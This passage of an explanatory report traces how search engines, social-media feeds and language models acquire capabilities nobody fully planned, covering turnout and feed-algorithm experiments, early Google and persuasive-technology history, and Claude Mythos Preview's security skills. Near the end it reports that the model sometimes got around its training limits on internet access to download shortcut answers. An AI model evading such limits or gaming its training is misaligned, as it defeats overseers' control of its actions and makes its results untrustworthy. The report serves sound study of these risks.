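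Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million matched users. They expected a smaller effect because presidential campaigns already work hard to get people to vote. Turnout was 0.24 percentage points higher among people assigned to get the messages, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44, after adjusting for whether they had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.17 points, which could have been chance.

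Jones and colleagues estimated that the 2012 messages produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. The direct total was higher than in 2010, despite the smaller effect per person, because Facebook had more users.

Facebook showed these messages to almost everyone, so they did not obviously favour a party. But as Epstein and Robertson report, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that the company could show such a message only to one party's supporters, which he called "digital gerrymandering".

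### Switching off the algorithms at Facebook and Instagram

Besides adding a voting message to the feed, researchers have tested changes to how it selects and orders posts. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both. From late September to late December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election, they gave some consenting users a chronological feed and left others with the usual algorithm.

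The change had a large effect on what people saw and did. Guess and colleagues report that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, one hypothesis was that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation on political issues. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

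One weakness of the experiment is that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. This could make the normal algorithm look better than it was, particularly on misinformation.

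The experiment also tested only the effect of taking the algorithm away from people who had already been using it. It included nobody who started using the algorithm for the first time.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. They worked without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological feed.

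The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 who had started with the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the 3,759 who had started with the algorithm.

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these:

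| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Algorithm to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Viewed Zelensky negatively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

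The people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from everyone else. The others had all recently used the algorithm, and their answers were similar whether they had used it for seven weeks, kept it throughout or just given it up. This is what one would expect if the algorithm changes people's opinions fairly quickly and the change lasts.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current events into one score, which matters because testing many outcomes separately will turn up some effects by chance. Switching the algorithm on moved the score 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

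Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers suggest that these attitudes are harder to change in seven weeks than opinions about current events.

### Why the effect lasted

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each kind of feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed. Liberal posts were also slightly more common in the algorithmic feed, at 33.0% against 32.0%. The largest differences were in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists was 21.5% in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic feed.

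Switching the algorithm on also led people to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Posts from these accounts would still appear if they went back to a chronological feed.

The researchers checked this by looking at the posts people would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share from conservative accounts was 9 points higher for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. But people who had switched away from the algorithmic feed followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who had kept it.

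This is a good explanation for why the effect might last, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues never switched the algorithm off again for people who had just started using it, which would have tested directly whether their new opinions lasted. Only 599 people, spread across all four groups, recorded their feeds at the end. Following conservative accounts can't easily explain the whole initial change either, since opinions of Zelensky moved by 7.4 points while the share of people following any such account rose by only 3.7. Some of the change probably came from reading the posts the algorithm selected.

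People had also chosen their original feed, and those who chose the chronological one were older, more often white and more often college graduates. The results held when the researchers weighted the two groups to match on characteristics like these. But people who change a default setting may differ in other ways, including how they react to political posts.

The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The experiment also covered only one platform at one time, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump, though earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he owned it. An algorithm that promoted different content could move opinions in another direction, or not at all.

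### What this means for the Meta result

The Meta experiment resembles the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off, and both found no change in political attitudes. On X, however, switching the algorithm on did have an effect. The Meta result is therefore good evidence that a few months of a chronological feed will not change the opinions of people who are used to an algorithm, but weak evidence that the algorithm never influenced them.

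Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also removes the accounts a person follows. As Gauthier and colleagues note, one experiment in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced reported votes for Trump relative to Biden, but the result missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

The difference could have other explanations. Facebook's algorithm may have had no consistent political slant, or the company's emergency measures may have hidden one. Researchers could find out by switching the algorithm on for people who have not been using it, but such people would be hard to find because the algorithm is the default.

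### Feelings about the other party

An experiment published in *Science* in November 2025 found that a feed can change affective polarisation. Tiziano Piccardi and co-workers used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this affected how people felt about the parties.

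The two results are compatible. Piccardi's team changed the position of hostile posts, so their experiment is better evidence about the effect of those posts. Switching on X's algorithm, as in Gauthier's experiment, changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see. That experiment is better evidence about the effect of the algorithm as it was in 2023.

Hostile posts can also affect readers immediately. In the audit of 806 Twitter users, Milli and colleagues asked people how each political tweet made them feel about the two sides. Compared with tweets from the chronological feed, tweets chosen by the algorithm made people feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). People answered for one tweet at a time, so the audit didn't measure how long the feelings lasted.

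The researchers then assembled a third feed from the tweets that people said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes a similar trade-off in a study of 715 X users. Its researchers found that the algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with users' values, so they built a browser extension that reorders feeds to suit those values. They warned that the extension might simply show people more of what they already like. The study compared feeds with values people already held, so its results are not evidence that the feed changed anyone's values.

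The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the whole algorithm. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans in the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Each person got a chronological feed, a feed designed to maximise engagement, or a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who posted a lot.

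Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

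This is good evidence that ranking for engagement can by itself produce more hostile feeds, because the researchers knew exactly what each algorithm did. It is weaker evidence about commercial platforms, whose algorithms may differ from the imitation. Bluesky's users also lean left, and two months may be too short for behaviour to change.

### Comparing the effects

The experiments that measured votes or opinions as percentages can be put on one scale:

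| Experiment | Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Biased search, unfamiliar candidates | Stated vote, straight after searching | 18.6 |
| Biased search, Indian election | Stated vote, straight after searching | 3.6 |
| X's algorithm switched on | Opinions after seven weeks | 4.7 to 7.4 |
| X's algorithm switched off | Opinions after seven weeks | None detected |
| Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms switched off | Political attitudes after three months | None detected |
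| Facebook voting message, 2010 | Turnout in official records | 0.39 |
| Facebook voting messages, 2012 | Turnout in official records | 0.24 |

Some of the differences come from what the researchers measured. Stating a preference for Gillard in a survey takes little effort, while voting means going to a polling station or posting a ballot. A search ranking can also be someone's only source of information about a foreign politician, but voters in a national election hear from campaigns, newspapers and relatives for months.

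The size of an experiment also limits which effects it can detect. The 95% interval for the 4.7-point change on X runs from 0.7 to 8.7, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a real effect of half a point. The test of switching the algorithm off used three times as many people, but it could still have missed a change of one or two points. Facebook needed millions of people to detect its effect on turnout. A result of "none detected" therefore rules out large changes, but not smaller ones that could matter in a close election.

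Suppose that 10 million people vote in a two-candidate race, and a million of them are undecided, all of whom use the same biased search engine. If the bias moved their votes by 3.6 points, as in India, 36,000 people would change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 72,000 votes, or 0.72 points. A shift of 18.6 points would change the margin by about 3.7 points. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that the effect lasts until polling day and that the other candidate's campaign does nothing to counter it.

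For comparison, Epstein and Robertson cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News on local television moved 0.4–0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. They also note that half of US presidential elections were won by margins below 7.6%. Most of those margins would be too large for the Indian effect to overturn, but they report a margin of 0.24% in the 2010 Australian election.

A turnout message's effect on the margin of an election depends more on who receives it than on how much it raises turnout. If a platform sent a message to four million supporters of one candidate and raised their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, that candidate would gain 15,600 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Sending the same message to equal numbers of both candidates' supporters would raise turnout just as much per person but leave the margin roughly unchanged.

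The X result is harder to convert into votes because participants' opinions shifted but their party identification did not. Multiplying the 4.7 points by the number of people on X would also be wrong, because three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithm when the experiment began, and any lasting effect on them had probably already happened.

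## Did anyone plan or foresee these capabilities?

Some of the capabilities that search engines and social networks ended up with were intended, but nobody seems to have planned all of them. Google's founders wanted records of people's searches before they had a company, and early Facebook staff wanted as much of people's time as they could get. There is much less evidence that anyone set out to infer people's sexuality or change their votes. Facebook's researchers warned executives about divisive content, but by then the company's algorithms were already selecting what more than a billion people saw.

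### What Brin and Page expected

In their 1998 paper on Google, Brin and Page expected that by 2000 a complete index of the web would contain over a billion documents and the top search engines would handle hundreds of millions of queries a day. In late 1997 AltaVista, a leading engine, claimed to handle roughly 20 million a day.

The prediction about the number of web pages was correct. In January 2000, a survey by the search company Inktomi and the NEC Research Institute found at least a billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's a Very Wide Web* (2000). Google announced a billion-page index that June, although InternetNews' *Google Launches Super Search Engine* reported that it had fully indexed only 560 million pages and partially indexed another 500 million.

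Their forecast for queries was probably too high. In a press release, Google (2001) reported more than 60 million searches a day by the end of 2000, including those from partner sites. Google (2006) later put the figure at over 100 million in a company history. The press release is more reliable because Google wrote it at the time, and the encyclopedia entry *Google Inc* also dates the 100 million mark to 2001. AltaVista reported about 50 million searches a day in 2000, so the two engines together handled roughly 110 million. Google (2004) reported that it alone had passed 200 million by February 2004.

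Brin and Page underestimated how far Google could grow. They designed it for 100 million pages and thought that going far beyond this would make it much more complex. By the end of 2000, its index had 1.3 billion pages.

In an appendix, they also estimated when a small company could afford to index everything that everyone in the United States wrote in a year. They assumed that 250 million people each wrote 10 kilobytes a day, or very roughly 1,700 words:

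$$250{,}000{,}000 \times 10\ \text{KB} \times 365 \approx 850\ \text{TB}$$

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page estimated that everything people in the United States wrote in a year would come to 850 terabytes. They assumed that indexing one terabyte was already affordable and that computing power would double every 18 months. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so indexing all 850 terabytes would be affordable in 15 years, around 2013. They gave this as an example of the "amazing possibilities" of centralised indexing, and did not discuss whether the people whose writing was indexed would object. Google took a step in this direction in 2004 with Gmail, which gave each user a gigabyte of searchable email and showed advertisements related to the messages.

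### What they left out

Brin and Page wanted usage data for research but described few uses for it. They planned to take account of a user's location, and had experimented with personalising PageRank by giving more weight to someone's home page or bookmarks. They asked trusted users to rate results to help tune the ranking. They did not mention learning to spell from people's corrections, predicting clicks on advertisements, tracking an epidemic or identifying users.

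Page's biography at the end of the paper lists "personal data mining" among his interests. The phrase could mean analysing data about other people or helping people search their own files, so it is weak evidence of a plan.

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, Google's founders, gave their clearest warning about advertising. They expected search engines that depended on it to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine selling phone advertisements could justify that result to its advertisers. They also noticed that a major search engine did not return an airline's home page for a search on the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search.

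Brin and Page worried most about bias that would be very hard to detect. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of their competitors. They wrote about the effect of this bias on markets and did not mention elections. Epstein and Robertson later tested much the same ability with politicians in place of companies.

They cited Open Text as a company that had gone too far, because it had reportedly sold places at the top of its results. Search Engine Land's *2000 In Review* gives a milder account, in which Open Text clearly marked its paid listings in 1996 and dropped them after an outcry. In 1998, GoTo launched a search engine that sold every place to the highest bidder.

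Google began selling advertisements linked to search terms in 2000. Its founders had foreseen that advertisers' interests would conflict with users', but they had not written that advertising would also give a search company a reason to build profiles of its users.

### Accident or discovery

One explanation is that these capabilities were accidents. Facebook had used the Like button for four years before outside researchers showed what it could reveal. AOL and Netflix gained nothing from publishing records that could identify their customers. In Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, Parker, Facebook's first president, says he may not have understood the "unintended consequences" of a network with one or two billion users.

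A plan written before a capability existed would be evidence against the view that the capability was an unplanned side effect. Google's 2003 patent application for profiling users comes close to such a plan. There is no comparable document for the capability to change people's political opinions.

Another explanation is that companies found the capabilities by accident and then deliberately exploited them, as Zuboff (2019) says Google did with its query logs. She quotes the journalist Kenneth Cukier, who wrote that other search engines of the 1990s could have learned from their logs but did not, and that Yahoo saw the potential around 2000 but did nothing with it. If so, having the data was not enough, and Google chose what to do with it.

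The evidence is consistent with Zuboff's explanation that Google collected the logs for other reasons and later tried to use them to profile people, but some of her dates need adjusting. She places the turn towards targeting individuals in late 2000, yet Google's press release of February 2001 still described matching advertisements to keywords that advertisers had selected. The patent application is much clearer evidence of profiling, and it came almost three years after the turn she describes.

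Google was tracking the public's interests before searches for Carol Brady surged in April 2002. In 2001 it launched Google Zeitgeist, which listed rising and falling searches. That September it released figures on what people had searched for on the day of the World Trade Center attacks, as eWeek's *Search Sites Report Surge In Attack-Related Queries* (2001) reported. The Carol Brady searches may have shown staff how precise the logs were, but Google already knew it could use the logs to follow events.

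### Persuasion as a design aim

A third explanation is that people in the technology industry wanted to influence users from early on. In April 1998, the same month Brin and Page presented Google at a conference, the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg presented *Persuasive Computers*, a paper on computers designed to change people. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts, so it requires intent. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them unless an umbrella manufacturer somehow caused the rain.

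Fogg wrote that machines have no intentions, so a computer is a persuasive technology only if someone intends it to change attitudes or behaviour. That person could be the designer of a video game about healthy habits, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser, or a dieter who buys a calorie counter.

By this definition, Facebook's feed was a persuasive technology in 2018, because the company wanted people to post more. If the feed also made political parties angrier, that effect would not count as persuasion unless someone had intended it. Fogg called such results unintended side effects and said that researchers had a duty to look for them and publish what they found.

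Most of his examples were benign, such as an imagined recycling bin that displayed a growing tree as people added paper. But he also listed technologies he considered ethically questionable, including a slot machine that used animation to make gambling more compelling and an installation program that sent people's personal information to a company. He urged designers to avoid deception and respect privacy.

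He only partly foresaw where persuasion would happen. He advised researchers not to concentrate on desktop computers, because people mostly make decisions while doing other things. The advice suited the smartphones that came later, but Facebook first grew on desktop and laptop computers.

Fogg turned to Facebook in 2007, three years after it launched, and taught students to build apps for it. The students also studied how casinos keep people gambling and how trainers use clickers to reward dogs, according to his former student Tristan Harris in WNYC Studios' *A History of Persuasion*. People installed the students' apps more than 16 million times in ten weeks, and the apps earned over $1 million from advertising (Connected Learning Alliance, 2011). The students had planned to engage people, but Fogg said in an interview with the blogger Christopher Carfi that nobody could have predicted this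 success (Carfi, 2008, *BJ Fogg on Persuasive Technology*).

In STVP's *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2024), a talk at Stanford, Harris says that his project partner Mike Krieger used many of the class's techniques when he co-founded Instagram. This directly links the research to a major product, although the link depends on a classmate's recollection. There is no similar link to the original design of Facebook.

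The best-known evidence about Facebook comes from the 2017 interview in which Parker spoke of unintended consequences. He said the builders of these applications had asked how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". They gave people a small reward whenever someone liked or commented on their posts, which encouraged them to post again. Parker said that he, Zuckerberg and Instagram's Kevin Systrom had understood that this exploited a weakness in human psychology.

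Parker stopped being Facebook's president in 2005, and the Like button didn't arrive until 2009, so his account mixes what he knew as president with what he learned later. He had also become a critic of social media, which may have made the early plans seem more calculating in retrospect. YouTube's use of watch time from 2012 and Facebook's 2018 points system are better evidence that companies designed for engagement, because they were decisions about the products themselves.

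These decisions support the claim that companies wanted to influence how much people watched and posted, but they don't show that companies wanted to influence what people believed. Evidence that companies set targets for users' opinions, as they did for engagement, would make the case for deliberate design much stronger. The claim that some apps are addictive by design has since reached the courts.

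People in Fogg's field foresaw some political uses. The Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab's account of its ethics work describes a 2006 warning about the political use of "persuasion profiles", which record the tactics that work on a particular person. The warning came ten years before Cambridge Analytica's work on the 2016 election. Fogg also says he warned the US Federal Trade Commission in 2006 about the dangers of future technologies.

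Critics think the field did too little. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* quotes the researcher Bran Knowles, who argued that computing researchers had not seriously examined whether these techniques were manipulative. Fogg's 1998 paper did discuss ethics, but it mainly proposed educating people about persuasion, which gives designers no reason to give up a profitable technique.

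### What Facebook's researchers told the company

In 2016 a Facebook researcher found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site, according to internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2020. She also reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools.

That figure measures how people found the groups, not how many would have stayed out without a recommendation, since some might have searched for the groups themselves. It also covers only suggestions of groups to join, not the order of posts in the feed.

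In a broader internal presentation in 2018, staff told executives that Facebook's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. They warned that, if left unchecked, the algorithms would show people more and more divisive content to keep their attention. The presentation is good evidence of what executives heard, but weaker evidence that the algorithms were making society more divided, a question the later Meta experiment did not settle.

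Staff also proposed remedies, including one to reduce the influence of extremely active users, whose likes and comments disproportionately affected what other people saw. According to the *Journal*, Zuckerberg approved that change but told staff to cut its strength by 80%.

Warnings continued after Facebook began to favour posts that started conversations. Hagey and Horwitz reported in 2021 that the company's data scientists had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2020 staff suggested removing the boost the algorithm gave to posts it predicted would be reshared through long chains of people. One of them wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it substantially reduced the company's measure of meaningful interactions.

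In response to the 2020 report, Facebook said it had learned a lot since 2016 and had built a strong team to deal with such problems. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of that work, said the *Journal* had ignored important changes, such as limits on which groups Facebook recommended. In 2021 a spokesman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The point about partisan divisions is true of the United States, but the researchers had claimed only that Facebook's systems were making the problem worse.

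By 2018, Facebook's executives had heard that the platform could divide people, so they foresaw any later effect of this kind. The documents don't show that the company wanted to divide people.

### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases. "Deliberate use" means the earliest known date when someone set out to use the capability, not counting studies of whether it existed. The exception is Facebook's voting message, which was both a study and a real campaign.

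| System and stated aim | Capability | Route | First public evidence | Earliest warning or hint | Deliberate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query logs: answer searches | Track a population's interests | By-product data | 2001, Google Zeitgeist | 1998, Brin and Page expect usage data to support research | 2001 |
| Query logs: answer searches | Infer private facts about a user | By-product data | 2006, AOL's search log | 1998, Fogg questions software that collects personal data | By 2003, Google's patent application |
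| Search rankings: show useful pages first | Shift undecided voters | Control over order | 2015, Epstein and Robertson | 1998, Brin and Page warn of hidden commercial bias | None shown in an election |
| Netflix ratings: recommend films | Identify subscribers | By-product data | 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov | 2006, AOL's search log | None known |
| Facebook Likes: approve of posts | Infer personality and private traits | By-product data | 2013, Kosinski and colleagues | 2006, Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab warns of persuasion profiles | 2014, data collection for Cambridge Analytica |
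| Facebook's feed: start conversations | Encourage angrier political posts | Optimisation | 2021, Hagey and Horwitz | 2018, internal presentation | None shown |
| Facebook's feed: show friends' posts | Raise turnout | Control over order | 2012, Bond and colleagues | 2014, Zittrain's "digital gerrymandering" | 2010 |

Companies were working on two of these capabilities, inferring private facts from searches and raising voter turnout, before the public had good evidence of them. Outsiders who relied on published research would have learned about both late.

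Most early warnings described something slightly different from what later happened. Brin and Page worried about favours to companies, and Fogg's example of data collection was an installation program, not a search engine. A reader in 1998 would have had little reason to think of voters or search histories, though these passages are easy to recognise as warnings in hindsight.

### Merton's explanations

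In his 1936 article, Merton gave several reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. He also warned that people revise their stated purposes afterwards, like a rider who falls off a horse and claims to have been dismounting. His reasons can overlap, and it is easy to find one that fits after the event, but they help separate what a system's builders could not have known from what they neglected.

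The simplest reason for not foreseeing a capability is ignorance. Merton pointed out that knowledge takes time and effort to get, so people often have to act without it. Google, for example, could not have tracked flu from its search logs without official figures to compare them with. Facebook's engineers might have suspected in 2009 that Likes would reveal private traits, but they could not have known how accurately without a study like Kosinski and colleagues'.

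Error is different, because people have the relevant knowledge but misjudge it. Merton thought people often err by assuming that a method that worked before will keep working. Removing names protects people when each record contains little else, but AOL and Netflix wrongly assumed it would also work for long histories of searches or film ratings. Netflix had less excuse, because it released its data after reporters had identified an AOL user.

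Merton also described people who want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow. Google's investors were demanding revenue in 2000, and Facebook was worried about a fall in comments in 2017. Such urgency helps explain why a company might ignore effects it could have foreseen, and why a warning might not be enough, as when Facebook's staff proposed a change that threatened the measure the company was trying to raise.

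Basic values can also keep people from asking where an action will lead, because the action feels right in itself. Merton's example was the Protestant belief in hard work and thrift, which made people rich and so weakened their thrift. In a 2016 memo that BuzzFeed News published two years later, the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that connecting more people was good even if some of them used the connection to bully or kill. Bosworth later said he had written it to provoke debate and did not agree with it, and Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. Belief in open research was part of the reason AOL released its search log.

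Merton's last reason was that a public prediction can change what people do. Marx had predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated. Merton thought this prediction had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the concentration. PageRank had a related problem once website owners began to trade links to raise their rankings. Brin and Page had believed that a personalised version of PageRank could be almost impossible to mislead.

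A warning can also change behaviour, which may make it look mistaken. Google kept its early advertisements separate from its search results, perhaps partly because its founders had criticised companies that sold places in their search results. If so, the warning helped prevent the most obvious form of the bias they had predicted, but the profiling, which they had not written about, went ahead.

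## Do language models gain capabilities in the same way?

Language models gain some of their capabilities as search engines and feeds do, from by-product data and from optimisation. They also gain many through skill transfer, in which training on a broad mix of text and tasks makes a model good at tasks its developers never specified. Developers rely on this because they want a general-purpose assistant and can't prepare it for every request. The best-studied capabilities gained this way are breaking into software, changing people's opinions and working out who wrote an anonymous post.

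### How predicting text teaches other skills

In the first stage of training, a language model estimates what comes next in a text, one word or part of a word at a time. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for these estimates:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *N* is the number of words, *x_t* is the word that came next, and *p* is the probability the model gave that word after seeing the earlier ones. Suppose a recipe for four people needs 200 grams of flour, and the next line gives the amount for six. If the model raises the probability of the correct answer, 300, from 10% to 90%, its penalty falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Training therefore pushes the model towards multiplying by one and a half, although its developers gave it only the task of predicting text.

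An early example came in 2017, when Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. The researchers could sort film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy using that unit alone, and could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing the unit's value. They had hoped the model would learn something useful for such tasks, but were surprised to find sentiment in a single unit.

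OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Someone could type three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word and get its translation. With some worked sums in its prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The researchers found fewer than 1% of the three-digit problems in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

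OpenAI expected GPT-3 to learn from its prompt, because the smaller GPT-2 had already done some tasks without being trained specifically for them. But OpenAI had not listed in advance what GPT-3 would learn to do. Researchers still disagree about whether such abilities appear as abruptly as they seem to.

After the first stage, developers now train models extensively on particular tasks, such as fixing faulty programs. Skill at these tasks can transfer to others too. To fix a program that crashes on an odd input, a programmer has to work out what the program does with that input, which an attacker also needs to know.

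### The security skill of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this, and that the skill "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

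In one test, models had to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level security puzzles it was given. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

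AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not limited to one company's models.

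Nobody was defending these simulated networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests are good evidence that Mythos Preview can attack a small, badly protected network once it has access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Transfer or direct training

Some AI researchers outside Anthropic suspect that the company trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning very well because there is a vast amount of free software to practise on, and a computer can check whether an attack worked, so developers can reward success without paying human judges. The sceptics also point out that Mythos Preview improved much more at security than at most other things. In their experience, a larger model gets somewhat better at nearly everything, and a large improvement in one area usually follows training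 in that area.

The uneven improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack has many steps and all of them have to work. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and general improvement raises a model's chance of getting each one right from 80% to 95%:

$$0.80^{20} \approx 0.01 \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The model goes from almost never completing the attack to completing it more than a third of the time. AISI's results are similar. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times.

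In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic described its models' existing security skills as "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants". But it also said a small team had deliberately made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Mythos Preview was trained similarly, its skill at finding flaws was partly intended, and only its skill at exploiting them could have been entirely unplanned.

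Training may also have rewarded the skill by accident. Anthropic reported that in about 0.01% of training episodes, Mythos Preview got around limits on its internet access and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut to the answer. If there were hundreds of millions of episodes, as one outside estimate suggests, this happened tens of thousands of times. The model could have learned something about getting past barriers each time, but it could equally have repeated one simple trick and learned very little.

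Later models offer better evidence. ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's security skills during training, and Anthropic said it had deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks. Opus 5 still came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws, but it was well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 was also far behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits.

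So skill at finding flaws seems to transfer from general training. Great skill at exploiting them may need something more, though the Opus and Mythos models may differ in size and in many other ways besides their security training. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, also found a clear jump in exploiting flaws and a less certain one in finding them.

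Anthropic could resolve most of this by disclosing whether any training task rewarded the model for finding or exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data only generally, as public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. It also mentions snapshots of the model that the company took during training, on which an auditor could run security tests. Steady growth in the skill alongside general coding ability would be evidence for transfer, while a jump just after security tasks began would be evidence for direct training. A more convincing but much more expensive test would be to repeat the later training without any security tasks and see how much of the skill disappeared.

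The dispute is about whether Anthropic planned the skill. The company certainly foresaw that its models would get better at security, because it had been measuring their progress for several years.

### What makes a model persuasive

Developers want models that know a lot and explain it clearly, and these qualities also help in an argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of several changes to a model increased its persuasiveness. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared how much people agreed with a political statement to how much a control group did, which had no persuasive conversation.

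To isolate the effect of model size, they gave a range of open models the same later training. They measured size by the amount of computing that went into a model's first stage of training. Across all the models, the persuasive effect grew with the logarithm of this amount, *C*:

$$\text{gain in percentage points} = 1.59 \times \log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}$$

A model with ten times the computing would therefore shift opinions by another 1.59 points. Other changes did more:

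| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
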